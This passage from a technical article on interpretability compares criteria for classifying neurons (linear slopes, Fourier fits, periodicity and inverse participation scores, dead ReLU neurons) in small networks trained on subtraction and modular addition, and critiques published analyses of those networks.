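where the waves complete a whole number of cycles between 0 and 99. Its fitted slope is exactly 0.0011, so it passes. But the variance of $a-b$ over all pairs is 1,666.5, which gives the linear part a variance of $0.0011^2\times1666.5$, or about 0.002. The two cosines have a variance of $\tfrac12$ each. The line therefore explains about 0.2% of what this neuron does. Computing the fraction of variance explained along with the slope would expose such a case at once:

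$$R^2=\frac{c_1^2\times1666.5}{\text{variance of the pre-activation}}$$

Anders does not give the distribution of slopes, so we can't tell how many of the 270 neurons have slopes just above the threshold.

More seriously, the slope alone has no fixed meaning. If you multiply a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights by 10, and divide all its outgoing weights by 10, the network still gives the same output for every input, because ReLU turns ten times the input into ten times the output. But the neuron's slope is ten times larger. With a suitable factor, you could move any neuron with a nonzero slope above or below the threshold without changing any prediction. Training tends to keep weights within a certain range, so slopes in the same network are probably somewhat comparable, but nothing guarantees it.

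The remedy is to include the output weights. The sign depends on the gap between the minus logit and the plus logit, and neuron $i$ changes that gap by its activation times $W_{-,i}-W_{+,i}$, the difference between its two entries in the neuron-logit map. While the neuron is active, each step of $b-a$ therefore changes the gap by

$$s_i=-c_{1,i}\,(W_{-,i}-W_{+,i})$$

Rescaling the neuron doesn't change this number. Suppose neuron 17 had output weights of −0.2 for plus and 0.3 for minus (invented values). Then $s_i$ would be $0.024\times0.5=0.012$, and on 0 − 99 the neuron would widen the gap by $2.50\times0.5=1.25$. A neuron with a slope of −0.001 would need output weights 24 times as large to match it.

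The sign of the slope is also worth checking, because the rule uses $|c_1|$ and so accepts both positive and negative slopes. Neuron 17 has a negative slope and is active when $b$ is larger. A neuron with a positive slope and no constant would be active when $a$ is larger, where the two sign logits are flat. If many of the 270 neurons have positive slopes, then either their effects on the sign logits cancel or their output weights to those logits are small. In both cases, they aren't doing what the algorithm describes.

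Anders didn't report two controls that would have strengthened the study a good deal. The first is to rank the neurons by the size of $s_i$, keep only the top 10, then the top 20 and so on, with the rest held at their averages, and see how many are needed to bring accuracy back to about 98.5%. Perhaps 40 would be enough, in which case calling 270 important would be misleading. The second is to remove a random set of 270 neurons. It would contain about 142 of the selected neurons by chance, so removing it would probably lower accuracy too, and one can't judge the fall to 12.7% without knowing by how much.

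It also covers only one trained network. The later *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* covers far more networks and proposes an exact algorithm for subtraction. But it uses numbers split into digits and analyzes whole blocks of neurons, so it doesn't show whether other networks with one token per number would also learn a default sign and a set of sloping neurons.

### A slope of zero does not make a neuron constant

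Neurons with a large slope are linear, but those with almost no slope aren't all near-constant. The pre-activation of neuron 22, for example, swings up and down strongly as $a$ and $b$ change, even though its slope is close to zero.

The formula for $c_1$ shows what goes wrong when a pre-activation is the same for $(a,b)$ as for $(b,a)$. Swapping the numbers leaves $n_i$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $a-b$, so the terms for each pair and its swap cancel in the sum. The slope is then exactly zero, however much the neuron varies. This happens for $\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)$, and also for functions as ordinary as $a+b$ and $|a-b|$. One token later, when the subtraction network predicts the number, its pre-activations are nearly the same for 46 − 16 and 16 − 46, so fitting this line over all pairs at that position would give slopes near zero throughout the layer.

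There is a mistake in the other direction too. A neuron can have a healthy slope and contribute nothing, because its pre-activation never rises above zero. Five invented neurons show how the cases differ. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) before and after ReLU:

| Pre-activation | Passes the slope rule? | Standard deviation of the pre-activation | Share of inputs on which it is active | Standard deviation of the activation |
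|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.024(a − b) + 0.126 | yes | 0.98 | 55% | 0.61 |
| −0.024(a − b) − 5 | yes | 0.98 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.0015(a − b) | yes | 0.06 | 49.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.0005(a − b) + 3 | no | 0.02 | 100% | 0.02 |
| cos(wa) + cos(wb) | no | 1.00 | about half | 0.58 |

The first neuron is the line fitted to neuron 17. The second has the same slope and the same standard deviation before ReLU, but its highest value before ReLU is −2.6, on 0 − 99. ReLU therefore always outputs 0, and deleting the neuron would change nothing. The last neuron fails the slope rule and varies about as much as the first.

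### Sorting out the neurons that do little

Before fitting anything, it helps to set aside the neurons that do little, because a fit to one of them describes something the network barely uses. The following steps are a suggestion, not an established method, and their cut-off is arbitrary.

1. **Run every input and record both values.** For each neuron, store the pre-activation and the activation at the token position that produces the chosen output. For the subtraction network that means 10,000 values of each, at the equals sign.
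2. **Compute the share of inputs on which the neuron is active**, meaning that its pre-activation is above zero.
3. **Compute the standard deviation of the pre-activation and of the activation.** They can differ a lot, as the second neuron in the table shows.
4. **Multiply the variation by the output weight.** For the sign, this is the standard deviation of the activation times $|W_{-,i}-W_{+,i}|$. When there are many possible answers, use the standard deviation of the neuron's whole column in the neuron-logit map in place of that difference. The standard deviation ignores any push that is equal for every logit. The result is in units of logits, and rescaling the neuron does not change it.
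5. **Compare the result with the gaps that decide the answer.** Take the median gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one. If a neuron's typical effect is below, say, 1% of that gap, set it aside for now.

The neurons that this procedure sets aside are not all alike, and they call for different treatment.

Some neurons are always off. Their activation is zero on every input, so they add nothing to any logit, and deleting them is certain to leave this output unchanged. Identifying them requires no cut-off, because their share of active inputs is exactly zero. Their pre-activation may vary a great deal, so they aren't near-constant neurons in the strict sense, even though their output is constant. Each token position should be checked separately, because a neuron that is off at the equals sign may be active at the next token, where the network predicts the number.

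Others are always on but nearly constant, like the fourth neuron in the table, whose activation stays between 2.95 and 3.05. Such a neuron works as a bias, like $h_3$ in the hand-built network for $|a-b|$. Setting it to zero may do real damage, but replacing it with its average would do almost none. Some neurons that are always on are linear instead. For example, a neuron with pre-activation $-0.024(a-b)+5$ is active on every question and passes a full straight line to the logits, so it belongs with the linear neurons.

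The rest vary weakly, like the third neuron, which has a standard deviation of 0.04 after ReLU. Whether such a neuron matters depends on its output weights. If its two sign weights differ by 1, the third neuron would typically move the gap by about 0.04, which hardly matters, but if they differ by 100, it would move the gap by about 3.5, which could easily change the answer. Neurons with little effect individually may still matter together. If 100 neurons each move the gap by 1% of what is needed, in the same direction and on the same questions, together they supply the whole gap. So before discarding this group, it is worth replacing all of its neurons with their averages at once and measuring the loss.

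The remaining neurons have a real effect on the output, so their shape is worth checking. If a line in $a-b$ explains most of a neuron's variance, the neuron is linear. If the line explains little, the next step is to fit a wave.

### How a neuron can end up switched off

A trained network can contain neurons that are always off, partly because of how ReLU works. When a neuron's pre-activation is negative on every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so the gradient of the loss doesn't move them in any direction. This is the well-known "dying ReLU" problem.

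In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (August 2026), Memana proved that it can happen in modular addition with a prime $p$ of at least 5. The paper studies a network with a single neuron, whose pre-activation on the inputs $a$ and $b$ is $u(a)+v(b)$. The neuron's activation times $w(c)$ gives the logit of the answer $c$. Such a network can't learn the whole task. But He and colleagues had found that each neuron in larger networks tends to settle on a single frequency, and it was an open question whether a lone neuron that is active on at least one input when training starts must do the same.

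It need not, and the counterexample is simple enough to follow with numbers. Take $p=5$ and these starting weights:

- $u(0)=v(0)=0.1$, and every other entry of $u$ and $v$ is −1
- $w(0)=-1$, and every other entry of $w$ is 0

Of the 25 possible inputs, only 0 + 0 activates the neuron, with a pre-activation of 0.2. On all the others the sum is −0.9 or −2. The right answer to 0 + 0 is 0, but $w(0)$ is negative, so the neuron lowers the right logit whenever it is active. Training can reduce this harm in two ways: it can raise $w(0)$, or it can make the neuron less active. It does both at the same time, and what matters is which one finishes first. Call the pre-activation $s$, and let $g$ be the amount by which the other entries of $w$ exceed $w(0)$. Both shrink during training, but Memana shows that one combination of them never changes:

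$$g^2-\frac{p}{2(p-1)}\,s^2$$

At the start this equals $1-0.625\times0.04=0.975$, so $g$ must still be about 0.99 when $s$ reaches zero. The neuron therefore switches off long before its output weights stop being harmful, and nothing changes after that. The proof also shows that the switch-off takes at most about 3.2 units of training time for these numbers.

In $u$, the entry for 0 is 0 and the other four are −1. A single spike like this contains every frequency equally, so the frozen weights do not form a wave. Each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies accounts for $2/(p-1)$ of the variation, which is one half for $p=5$ and about 1.8% for $p=113$.

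Any check that looked only at pre-activations would also miss this dead neuron. Over the 25 inputs, its pre-activation is 0 once, −1 eight times and −2 sixteen times, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57, so it looks like a working neuron. Only the share of inputs on which it is active shows that it does nothing.

Any starting weights close enough to these lead to the same kind of outcome, so random starting weights will sometimes lead there too. The proof does not show how often, and the probability could be tiny. The main argument treats training as a continuous process without weight decay. An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana reviewed and edited, extends the result to ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, using all the inputs at every step. In that setting, the neuron can switch off at the first step. The appendix also describes a neuron that stays active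 permanently but responds strongly to only one input, in effect memorising a single sum. Neither argument covers Adam (a widely used training method that adapts its step sizes), momentum, or training on small batches.

Whether a neuron that is off on every input stays off depends on the network's design. In the one-hidden-layer network, a neuron's pre-activation depends only on its own weights, so once they stop changing, it stays off. In a transformer, the neurons share the embeddings and attention heads, which keep changing as long as any other neuron is still learning, so a neuron that is off could in principle come back on. This is a good reason to compute the share of active inputs on the finished network rather than earlier in training.

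## Fitting sines and cosines to find periodic neurons

Fitting a straight line misses oscillating neurons such as neuron 22 in Anders's subtraction network, so researchers fit sines and cosines to find them. Most of the published criteria come from work on modular addition. Some measure a neuron's activation, and others measure its pre-activation or the weights attached to it. The choice matters because a perfectly periodic neuron can pass one criterion and fail another.

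### Nine terms fitted to the activation

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations of the 512 neurons in their transformer for addition modulo 113. They compared each neuron with the network's five key frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency they used a degree-2 polynomial in sines and cosines, which can include products of two waves. With $w=2\pi k/113$, this gives nine terms:

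$$\begin{aligned}n(a,b)\approx{}&c_0+c_1\cos wa+c_2\sin wa+c_3\cos wb+c_4\sin wb\\&+c_5\cos wa\cos wb+c_6\cos wa\sin wb+c_7\sin wa\cos wb+c_8\sin wa\sin wb\end{aligned}$$

(The list omits squares such as $\cos^2wa$, which amount to a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency.)

The products of sines and cosines matter because $\cos(w(a+b))$ equals $\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$. Two of the four attention heads produce these products before the neuron layer, by mixing $a$ and $b$ in proportions that vary as waves. The neurons' ReLU then creates more of them.

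The fit is easy to compute. Over all 12,769 input pairs the nine terms are uncorrelated, so you can find each coefficient on its own: average the activation times the term, and divide by the term's average square. That average square is ½ for a single wave and ¼ for a product, so the fraction of variance explained is

$$R^2_k=\frac{\tfrac12(c_1^2+c_2^2+c_3^2+c_4^2)+\tfrac14(c_5^2+c_6^2+c_7^2+c_8^2)}{\text{variance of the activation}}$$

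For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the best single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Chance can't produce this, because if a neuron's activations were random noise, eight fitted waves out of a possible 12,768 would explain about 0.06% of the variance.

The threshold of 85% may in fact be too strict, because ReLU limits how well even an ideal neuron can score. Take a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly $\cos wa+\cos wb$. After ReLU, the best nine-term fit is approximately

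$$0.41+0.5\cos wa+0.5\cos wb+0.54\cos wa\cos wb$$

and it explains 96% of the variance. The remaining 4% is at multiples of the frequency, because ReLU creates such waves when it cuts off the negative values. Now take a neuron whose pre-activation is $\cos(w(a+b))$, exactly the function that the network needs. The fit explains only 84% of its activation, so this neuron would just fail.

### Frequency groups

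Nanda and colleagues then grouped the 433 neurons by the frequency that best explained each one. The group for $k$ = 14 has 44 neurons. The fits had used only activations, so the output weights provided a separate check. Each neuron's column in the neuron-logit map could contain any of 56 frequencies, but in these 44 columns only the sine and cosine of frequency 14 were more than negligible. Each column is therefore close to a single shifted cosine.

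The group produces a much cleaner wave than its members do. In the fitted example above, $\cos wa\cos wb$ is half $\cos(w(a+b))$ and half $\cos(w(a-b))$, and the useful half accounts for only about 11% of the neuron's variance. Adding up many neurons with suitable output weights removes most of the rest. Nanda and colleagues multiplied every neuron's activation by the cosine part of its output weights at $k$ = 14 and summed the results. The two largest terms were

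$$44.6\cos wa\cos wb-43.6\sin wa\sin wb\approx44.1\cos(w(a+b))$$

and this one wave explained 93.2% of the sum's variance. So if you want to know what a periodic neuron is for, you need to look at its group as well.

The 79 neurons that failed probably still take part in the same computation. The sines and cosines of the five key frequencies reproduce the whole neuron-logit map with an error under 0.55% of its size, so those 79 columns can contain very little of any other frequency unless they are much smaller than the rest. Some of these neurons may respond to two key frequencies at once, which no single-frequency fit could explain well. Others may be single-frequency waves that ReLU has distorted.

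### Two waves fitted to the pre-activation

Fitting the pre-activation avoids that distortion. McCracken and colleagues define a "simple neuron" as one whose pre-activation is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, both at the same frequency $k$:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-s_a)}{p}+\cos\frac{2\pi k(b-s_b)}{p}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are shifts. The definition also covers the output. The neuron's weight to the logit of answer $c$ has to be proportional to

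$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(c-s_a-s_b)}{p}$$

so the output wave has the same frequency, and its shift is the sum of the two input shifts.

The experiments covered transformers and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the simple-neuron fit had a very high $R^2$ in networks of every depth. In the later layers of the plain networks, replacing the real values with a sum of such waves, with one pair for each frequency found in the first layer, kept test accuracy at 100%.

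In transformers, the fit stopped working after the first layer. Neurons in later layers can receive the wave $\cos(w(a+b))$ directly from the layer before. A first-order fit, which has separate waves in $a$ and $b$ but no products of them, explains exactly 0% of this wave, because the wave averages to zero over all values of one input when the other is fixed. McCracken and colleagues found that some later neurons were simple, some followed $\cos(w(a+b))$ and some combined the two. Adding a term in $a+b$ made the fit work again.

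The first layer supplies both types of wave. After ReLU, the ideal simple neuron has about 74% of its variance in the separate waves and 22% in the product, and the next layer's weights determine which of these its neurons receive. In two-layer transformers, the share of second-layer neurons best fitted by first-order waves depended heavily on the training settings, and came close to 100% in only a small part of the range McCracken and colleagues searched.

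Two other problems can lower the $R^2$ of clearly periodic neurons. Neurons in narrow networks often have a weaker second frequency, which becomes rarer as the layer gets wider. A few neurons also have a half-integer frequency, such as 10½ cycles over the inputs. The best whole-number frequency would explain only about 40% of such a wave. If a neuron's two largest components are at neighbouring frequencies, such as 10 and 11, it is worth fitting a fractional frequency before classifying it as non-periodic.

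### Scoring the weights

In a network with one hidden layer and no attention, a neuron's input weights, one list for $a$ and one for $b$, completely determine the shape of its pre-activation, so running inputs is unnecessary.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, used this to score neurons. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen questions, long after a network has memorised its training set.) The networks in this March 2026 study have 256 ReLU neurons and add modulo 97. If $\hat w_k$ is the component of a weight list $w$ at frequency $k$, the periodicity score is the largest component divided by the average one:

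$$\text{per}(w)=\frac{\max_k|\hat w_k|}{\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{k=1}^{p-1}|\hat w_k|}$$

A pure cosine scores 48, while random weights typically score 2 to 3. The transform lists each wave twice, at $k$ and at $p-k$, so a pure cosine has two components of some size $M$ and 94 of size zero. Their average is $2M/96$, and dividing $M$ by that average gives the score of 48.

An older measure serves the same purpose. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used the inverse participation ratio, which physicists use to measure how concentrated a wave is:

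$$\text{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_k|\hat w_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k|\hat w_k|^2\right)^2}$$

If all $p$ components are equally large, the ratio is $1/p$. For a pure cosine, it is $2M^4/(2M^2)^2=\tfrac12$. Software that lists each frequency only once can give 1 instead, so thresholds for one convention do not apply to the other. Doshi and colleagues average the ratio over a neuron's two lists of input weights and its list of output weights.

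Both scores mostly depend on how much of the variance is at the dominant frequency. These are calculated values for $p$ = 97:

| Weights | Share of variance at the dominant frequency | Periodicity score | Inverse participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | about 9% | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Cosine with a lot of random noise | 56% | 7.5 | 0.16 |
| Ideal square wave | 81% | 16 | 0.33 |
| Cosine with a little random noise | 95% | 20 | 0.45 |
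| Pure cosine | 100% | 48 | 0.50 |

The periodicity score is very sensitive to noise near its maximum, falling from 48 to 20 when noise makes up just 5% of the variance. The maximum also depends on $p$. A pure cosine scores only 11 for $p$ = 23, so a threshold chosen for one modulus can't be used for another without adjustment. The share of variance in the second column has neither problem and is probably the best of the three to report.

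Swaroop computed the score for every neuron's input weights and found two separate clusters, with most neurons above 7.5 and the rest below 5. With the cut at 7.5, about 233 of the 256 neurons counted as "structured". This cut is fairly generous, since the table shows that a cosine can pass even if noise accounts for 44% of its variance. However, moving the cut anywhere between 6 and 9 changed the classification of at most two neurons per network.

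The structured neurons also passed the other two tests for a simple neuron. In all of them, the two input lists and the output list had the same dominant frequency, which would happen about once in 2,300 cases for a neuron with random weights. The output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, with a correlation of 0.9986 over 15 networks. The periodicity score uses neither result, so they are good evidence that the high-scoring neurons do modular addition.

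### Square waves

The table also suggests that the neurons were not simply cosines, because their scores were too low. The average over all neurons in the ReLU networks was about 14, close to the 16 of an ideal square wave. Swaroop plotted the weights and found that most had one of two values, one positive and one negative, with intermediate values only where the wave changed sign.

The shape of a wave with 40 cycles over 97 points is hard to see, so McCracken and colleagues reorder the inputs. For frequency $k$, they find the number $d$ for which $kd$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$, and read the values at 0, $d$, $2d$ and so on, modulo $p$. For example, with $p$ = 23 and $k$ = 3, $d$ is 8, because 3 × 8 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. Reading the values at positions 0, 8, 16, 1, 9, … turns three jagged cycles into one smooth one, which makes it easy to see whether the peaks are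 round or flat.

The input weights in the trained ReLU networks look like square waves with rounded corners. Swaroop measured the share of a neuron's input weights that lie within 10% of its upper or lower level. This share averaged 68% in the trained networks, compared with 100% for a perfect square wave and about 30% for a pure cosine. A perfect square wave also contains components at three and five times its main frequency, which are a third and a fifth as large as the main component. In the trained networks, these reached 0.22 and 0.07 of the main component as the layer got wider.

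With square-wave weights, a neuron works much like a logical "and". If the two levels are +1 and −1, the pre-activation is 2, 0 or −2, and only the 2 is still nonzero after ReLU. The neuron is therefore active only when $a$ and $b$ both fall in the positive half of their waves, which happens on about a quarter of all inputs.

He and colleagues had found cosines in a very similar ReLU network with $p$ = 23, and it isn't clear why the two results differ. Swaroop varied the activation function, width and modulus. Only ReLU networks produced square waves, but they did so at every modulus tested and at every width where the network learned the task well. Those experiments don't rule out the optimiser or the strong weight decay as the cause.

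Training might favour square waves because they are a little more efficient than cosines with ReLU. Swaroop built networks by hand with random phases and cosine output weights, and compared the two shapes of input weight. With 64 ReLU neurons, square waves gave 44% accuracy and cosines 37%. With 256, they gave 98.5% and 97.9%. When the neurons squared their pre-activations instead of applying ReLU, cosines did better, with 96% accuracy against 80% for square waves with 64 neurons. These results don't show that training produces square waves for this reason.

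### What the low scorers do

We can't tell from a low score alone whether a neuron is useless or is doing something that a single wave doesn't describe.

In Swaroop's ReLU networks, the low-scoring neurons contributed almost nothing. Setting all their outputs to zero changed accuracy by 0.04 percentage points on average, and their output weights were smaller than those of the structured neurons. The three dominant frequencies matched in about 96% of all neurons, but only about 91% passed the cut, so roughly half of the low scorers must also have had matching frequencies. Those neurons look like weak or unfinished versions of the structured ones.

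The same cut reduced accuracy more in networks that used SiLU or GELU, which are smooth functions that resemble ReLU. In the SiLU networks, keeping only the structured neurons removed about 14 of the 256 neurons, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.6%. In the GELU networks, it fell from 99.9% to 98.4%. All of these networks had two clearly separate clusters of scores, so a clear gap does not guarantee that the neurons below it are unimportant.

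Doshi and colleagues showed in October 2023 that low-scoring neurons can serve a separate function. They trained networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. Their main network has one hidden layer and squares its pre-activations. In one case, it trained on half of all possible sums, with 35% of those answers replaced. Without weight decay or similar measures, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers it had seen and still answered nearly all unseen sums correctly.

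The distribution of inverse participation ratios had two peaks, and Doshi and colleagues suspected that the neurons with low ratios had memorised the wrong answers while those with high ratios did the addition. To test this, they removed neurons one at a time in order of ratio. When they started from the lowest, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorised but stayed accurate on unseen sums. When they started from the highest, it kept the memorised wrong answers but lost accuracy on unseen sums. Because the two removals damage different abilities, they are much better evidence than a single fall in accuracy would be. The test also needs no threshold between low and high ratios.

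How the neurons split between the two groups depends on training. With enough weight decay, or with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), the low-scoring neurons almost disappeared and the network no longer memorised the wrong answers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activation by a learned factor, left the low scorers in place but gave them smaller factors. A neuron's influence on the answer could therefore shrink even if its input weights looked the same as before.

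In Swaroop's experiments, however, more neurons had intermediate scores as the share of wrong answers rose to 30%, and the gap between the clusters closed. Accuracy on unseen sums also fell below 1%, while Doshi and colleagues' network still did well with 35% wrong answers. The two studies differ in the activation function, the loss, the weight decay and the share of sums used for training (30% against a half), and any of these could explain the different results. The scores in a new network may therefore not form two peaks.

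A low score is even less informative early in training. When Swaroop's ReLU networks had memorised their training sums but got no unseen sums right, no neuron passed the cut, and the average score was 2.6, no better than for random weights. Even so, a network rebuilt from those neurons' dominant frequencies and phases got about 85% of unseen sums right. The periodicity score did not detect the structure already spread thinly over many neurons.

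### Choosing a criterion and a cut

Calculating how ideal neurons would score makes the choice easier. The values below assume a large $p$ and no bias:

| Pre-activation of the ideal neuron | Separate waves in a and b, fitted to the pre-activation | Nine terms, fitted to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine in a plus cosine in b | 100% | 96% |
| Square wave in a plus square wave in b | 81% | 76% |
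| Cosine of w(a + b) | 0% | 84% |

Every ideal square-wave neuron would fail the 85% threshold that Nanda and colleagues used for activations, even though its frequency and phase are clear. A threshold chosen for one criterion and one type of network therefore shouldn't be copied to another.

For a network with one hidden layer and no attention, the input weights are the best place to start, and the output list provides an independent check of the frequency and phase. Fitting the input weights doesn't work directly in a transformer, because a neuron's weights apply to the 128 numbers from the attention heads, not to $a$ and $b$. There it makes sense to record the pre-activation on every input pair and fit all nine terms to it. The nine terms cover both the simple neurons and those that follow $a+b$, and ReLU has not yet distorted the pre-activation. Fitting the activation afterwards is also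 useful, because its component at $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ shows how much a neuron can contribute to the right answer.

If you don't know the key frequencies, you can find them by applying the Fourier transform to the columns of the neuron-logit map and seeing which frequencies have large components. Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies of their other networks this way. Trying every frequency also works and is safer for neurons that don't affect the logits much, but it slightly raises the score a neuron can get by chance.

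None of these measures depends on the size of the weights or activations, so it is essential to remove neurons that do nothing before choosing a cutoff. In Swaroop's networks with squared pre-activations, an average of 151 neurons scored above 7.5. But 47% of all neurons had input weights below 0.0001, and once Swaroop excluded those, only 81 of the 151 remained. The other 70 or so had a recognisable wave in weights that were practically zero, and leaving them out did not change the accuracy.

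The next step is to plot the scores of all the remaining neurons. If there is an empty stretch between two clusters, the cut can go in the middle, then be moved to each end of the gap to count how many neurons change sides. Shuffling each neuron's weights and computing the scores again also helps, because it shows what chance produces in that network. If there is no gap, any cut is arbitrary, so it is better to rank the neurons and remove them in order, as Doshi and colleagues did, and to report the whole curve.

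Neurons below the cutoff still need to be checked, especially those with large output weights. Fitting two frequencies at once will identify neurons that mix frequencies, and allowing a fractional frequency will identify those that complete an extra half cycle. In a network trained on ordinary subtraction, where the value of $a-b$ matters and not only its position on a circle, a poor fit may also mean that the neuron has a linear trend as well as a periodic component.

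## Neurons that combine a line with oscillations

The pre-activations of many neurons in the subtraction network combine a linear slope with periodic waves. The waves hardly affect the prediction of the sign, but they matter for the next token, where the network must distinguish, say, 30 from 31. Anders traced this second prediction from input to output in *2 digit subtraction*, published on 22 December 2023.

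### Two heads select the larger and the smaller number

When the network predicts the absolute difference, the last token in its input is the sign. From that position, head 3 attends to the larger of $a$ and $b$, and head 0 attends to the smaller. The sign probably makes this easy, because a plus means the first number is larger and a minus means the second is. Heads 1 and 2 spread their attention over all the tokens.

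Anders checked this description by zeroing the attention of heads 1 and 2 and forcing heads 0 and 3 to attend only to the number they were supposed to pick. The loss fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168, so the simplification doesn't leave out anything the network needs.

Call the larger number $x$ and the smaller one $y$. Head 3 adds an amount $g_3(x)$ to a neuron's pre-activation and head 0 adds $g_0(y)$, so the pre-activation is

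$$n(x,y)=g_3(x)+g_0(y)+\text{constant}$$

This sum contains no product of a wave in $x$ and a wave in $y$, so ReLU has to create all such products. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads already computed some products of this kind.

### The fitted formulas

Each head's contribution to a neuron is a list of 100 values, one for each number from 0 to 99. Anders subtracted the best straight line from these lists and applied the Fourier transform. The strongest peaks were at 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per token, which is 33, 39 and 48 cycles over the whole range. Many peaks also had "feet", meaning extra power at the frequencies right next to them. Up to the choice of phases, the function fitted to each contribution was

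$$g(x)\approx mx+c+\sum_{k}\left[A_k\cos(\omega_kx+\phi_k)+B_k\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi x}{100}\right)\cos(\omega_kx+\psi_k)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the three frequencies and the $B_k$ terms produce the feet. It explained about 97% of the variance in the contributions overall. For neurons 5 and 17 it explained more than 99%, and for neuron 76, whose power is spread over many frequencies, about 90%. The fit has at least 11 free numbers for 100 values, so random noise would score about 10%, far below any of these.

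The pre-activations turned out to need a simpler formula, with only one frequency $\omega$ per neuron:

$$n(x,y)\approx m(x-y)+c+A_1\cos(\omega x+\phi_1)+A_2\cos(\omega y+\phi_2)$$

This one formula covers all of the roughly four classes of neuron Anders had expected, with either the line or the waves more prominent. Anders fitted it only to the questions on one side of $a=b$, because it would fit badly over all pairs of $a$ and $b$ at once, then copied the result to the other side by swapping the numbers.

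These are the results of putting the fitted functions in the network in place of the real values:

| What Anders replaced | Loss | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0181 | 99.94% | 6 |
| Head contributions | 0.0341 | 99.68% | 32 |
| Pre-activations | 0.0222 | 99.92% | 8 |
| Activations, as a line plus a product of waves | 2.496 | 19.79% | 8,021 |
| The same, with the product multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% | 121 |

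The fits match the pre-activations very well. Replacing each neuron's pre-activation with its fit, which uses six numbers and a frequency, caused only two extra wrong answers. After ReLU, the fits still explained 95% of the variance in the activations.

The result for the head contributions is less clear. Removing the terms for the feet raised the loss more than tenfold. But the formula for the pre-activations fits better without any such terms, even though a pre-activation is essentially the sum of two head contributions. Anders does not explain this. Repeating both fits with the frequencies free to vary would show whether the extra terms describe something real or compensate for slightly wrong frequencies.

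### What ReLU does to a line with waves on it

The last two rows of the table test an account of what happens after ReLU. Anders observed that ReLU turns separate waves in $x$ and $y$ partly into a product, and approximated the oscillating part of each activation by

$$A_3\cos(\omega x+\phi_1)\cos(\omega y+\phi_2)$$

Adding the linear part back gave an estimate of the whole activation. When these estimates replaced the actual activations, the network got only about one in five answers right. Multiplying every $A_3$ by 2π brought accuracy back to 98.79%.

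This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the boosted function no longer describes the neurons. An ideal neuron with pre-activation $\cos\omega x+\cos\omega y$ has an activation between 0 and 2, and the best-fitting product term has a coefficient of 0.54. Multiplying the coefficient by 2π raises it to 3.4, so the "activation" would often be well below zero, which is impossible for a ReLU output. The fraction of the activation's variance that the product explains drops from 22% to about −585%, so the neuron's average would be a far better description.

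The network probably recovers because the product contains the wave needed to compute the logits, and a large enough multiple of the product outweighs the errors in the rest of the approximation. So the experiment supports the claim that the product is useful, but not that the neurons output a line plus a product. Anders also introduced the factor of 2π after the first attempt failed, without deriving it. Trying every factor from 1 to 10 would at least show whether 2π is special.

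The likely flaw is that ReLU acts on the line and the waves together. Suppose the linear part has the value $L$ over a stretch of neighbouring questions, and two waves of height 1 sit on top of it. These are the calculated sizes of the waves after ReLU:

| Value of the linear part, L | Each separate wave | Product of the waves |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or lower | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
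| 1 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 2 or higher | 1 | 0 |

When $L$ is high, the neuron is always active and the waves pass through unchanged, so no product appears. When $L$ is very low, the neuron passes nothing on. The product is largest where the line crosses zero. The line therefore controls how much of the product a mixed neuron passes on, and a single $A_3$ for all questions cannot capture that. This would explain the failure without a boost, though nobody has tested it on this network.

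### From the neurons to the answer

The output weights match the neurons well. For an oscillating neuron, the column of the neuron-logit map is a wave over the possible answers $c$, at the same frequency as the neuron itself. The product term then contributes $A\cos(\omega x+\phi_1)\cos(\omega y+\phi_2)\cos(\omega c+\phi_3)$ to the logit of $c$, which expands into four waves:

$$\begin{aligned}\tfrac{A}{4}\big[&\cos(\omega(x-y-c)+\phi_1-\phi_2-\phi_3)+\cos(\omega(x-y+c)+\phi_1-\phi_2+\phi_3)\\&+\cos(\omega(x+y-c)+\phi_1+\phi_2-\phi_3)+\cos(\omega(x+y+c)+\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3)\big]\end{aligned}$$

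The useful wave is the one in $x-y-c$, which peaks at the right answer, $c=x-y$, if its phases cancel. The logits that Anders plotted depend only on the difference $x-y$, so the two waves in $x+y$ must largely cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Anders suspected that the phases cause this cancellation but ran out of time to check.

The plots cannot rule out the wave in $x-y+c$, which also depends only on the difference. With whole numbers of cycles over 100 tokens, this wave could produce a false peak at 70 for 46 − 16, where the answer is 30. A complete check would add up each of the four waves over all the neurons of one frequency and compare the heights of the sums.

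Even the useful waves would leave some answers hard to separate. If the three frequencies contribute equally, the right answer scores 3 and an answer that is wrong by 1 scores −2.24, but an answer that is wrong by 46 scores 2.23. Linear neurons could easily deal with such distant mistakes. Write $d$ for the difference $x-y$. Then

$$-(c-d)^2=2dc-c^2-d^2$$

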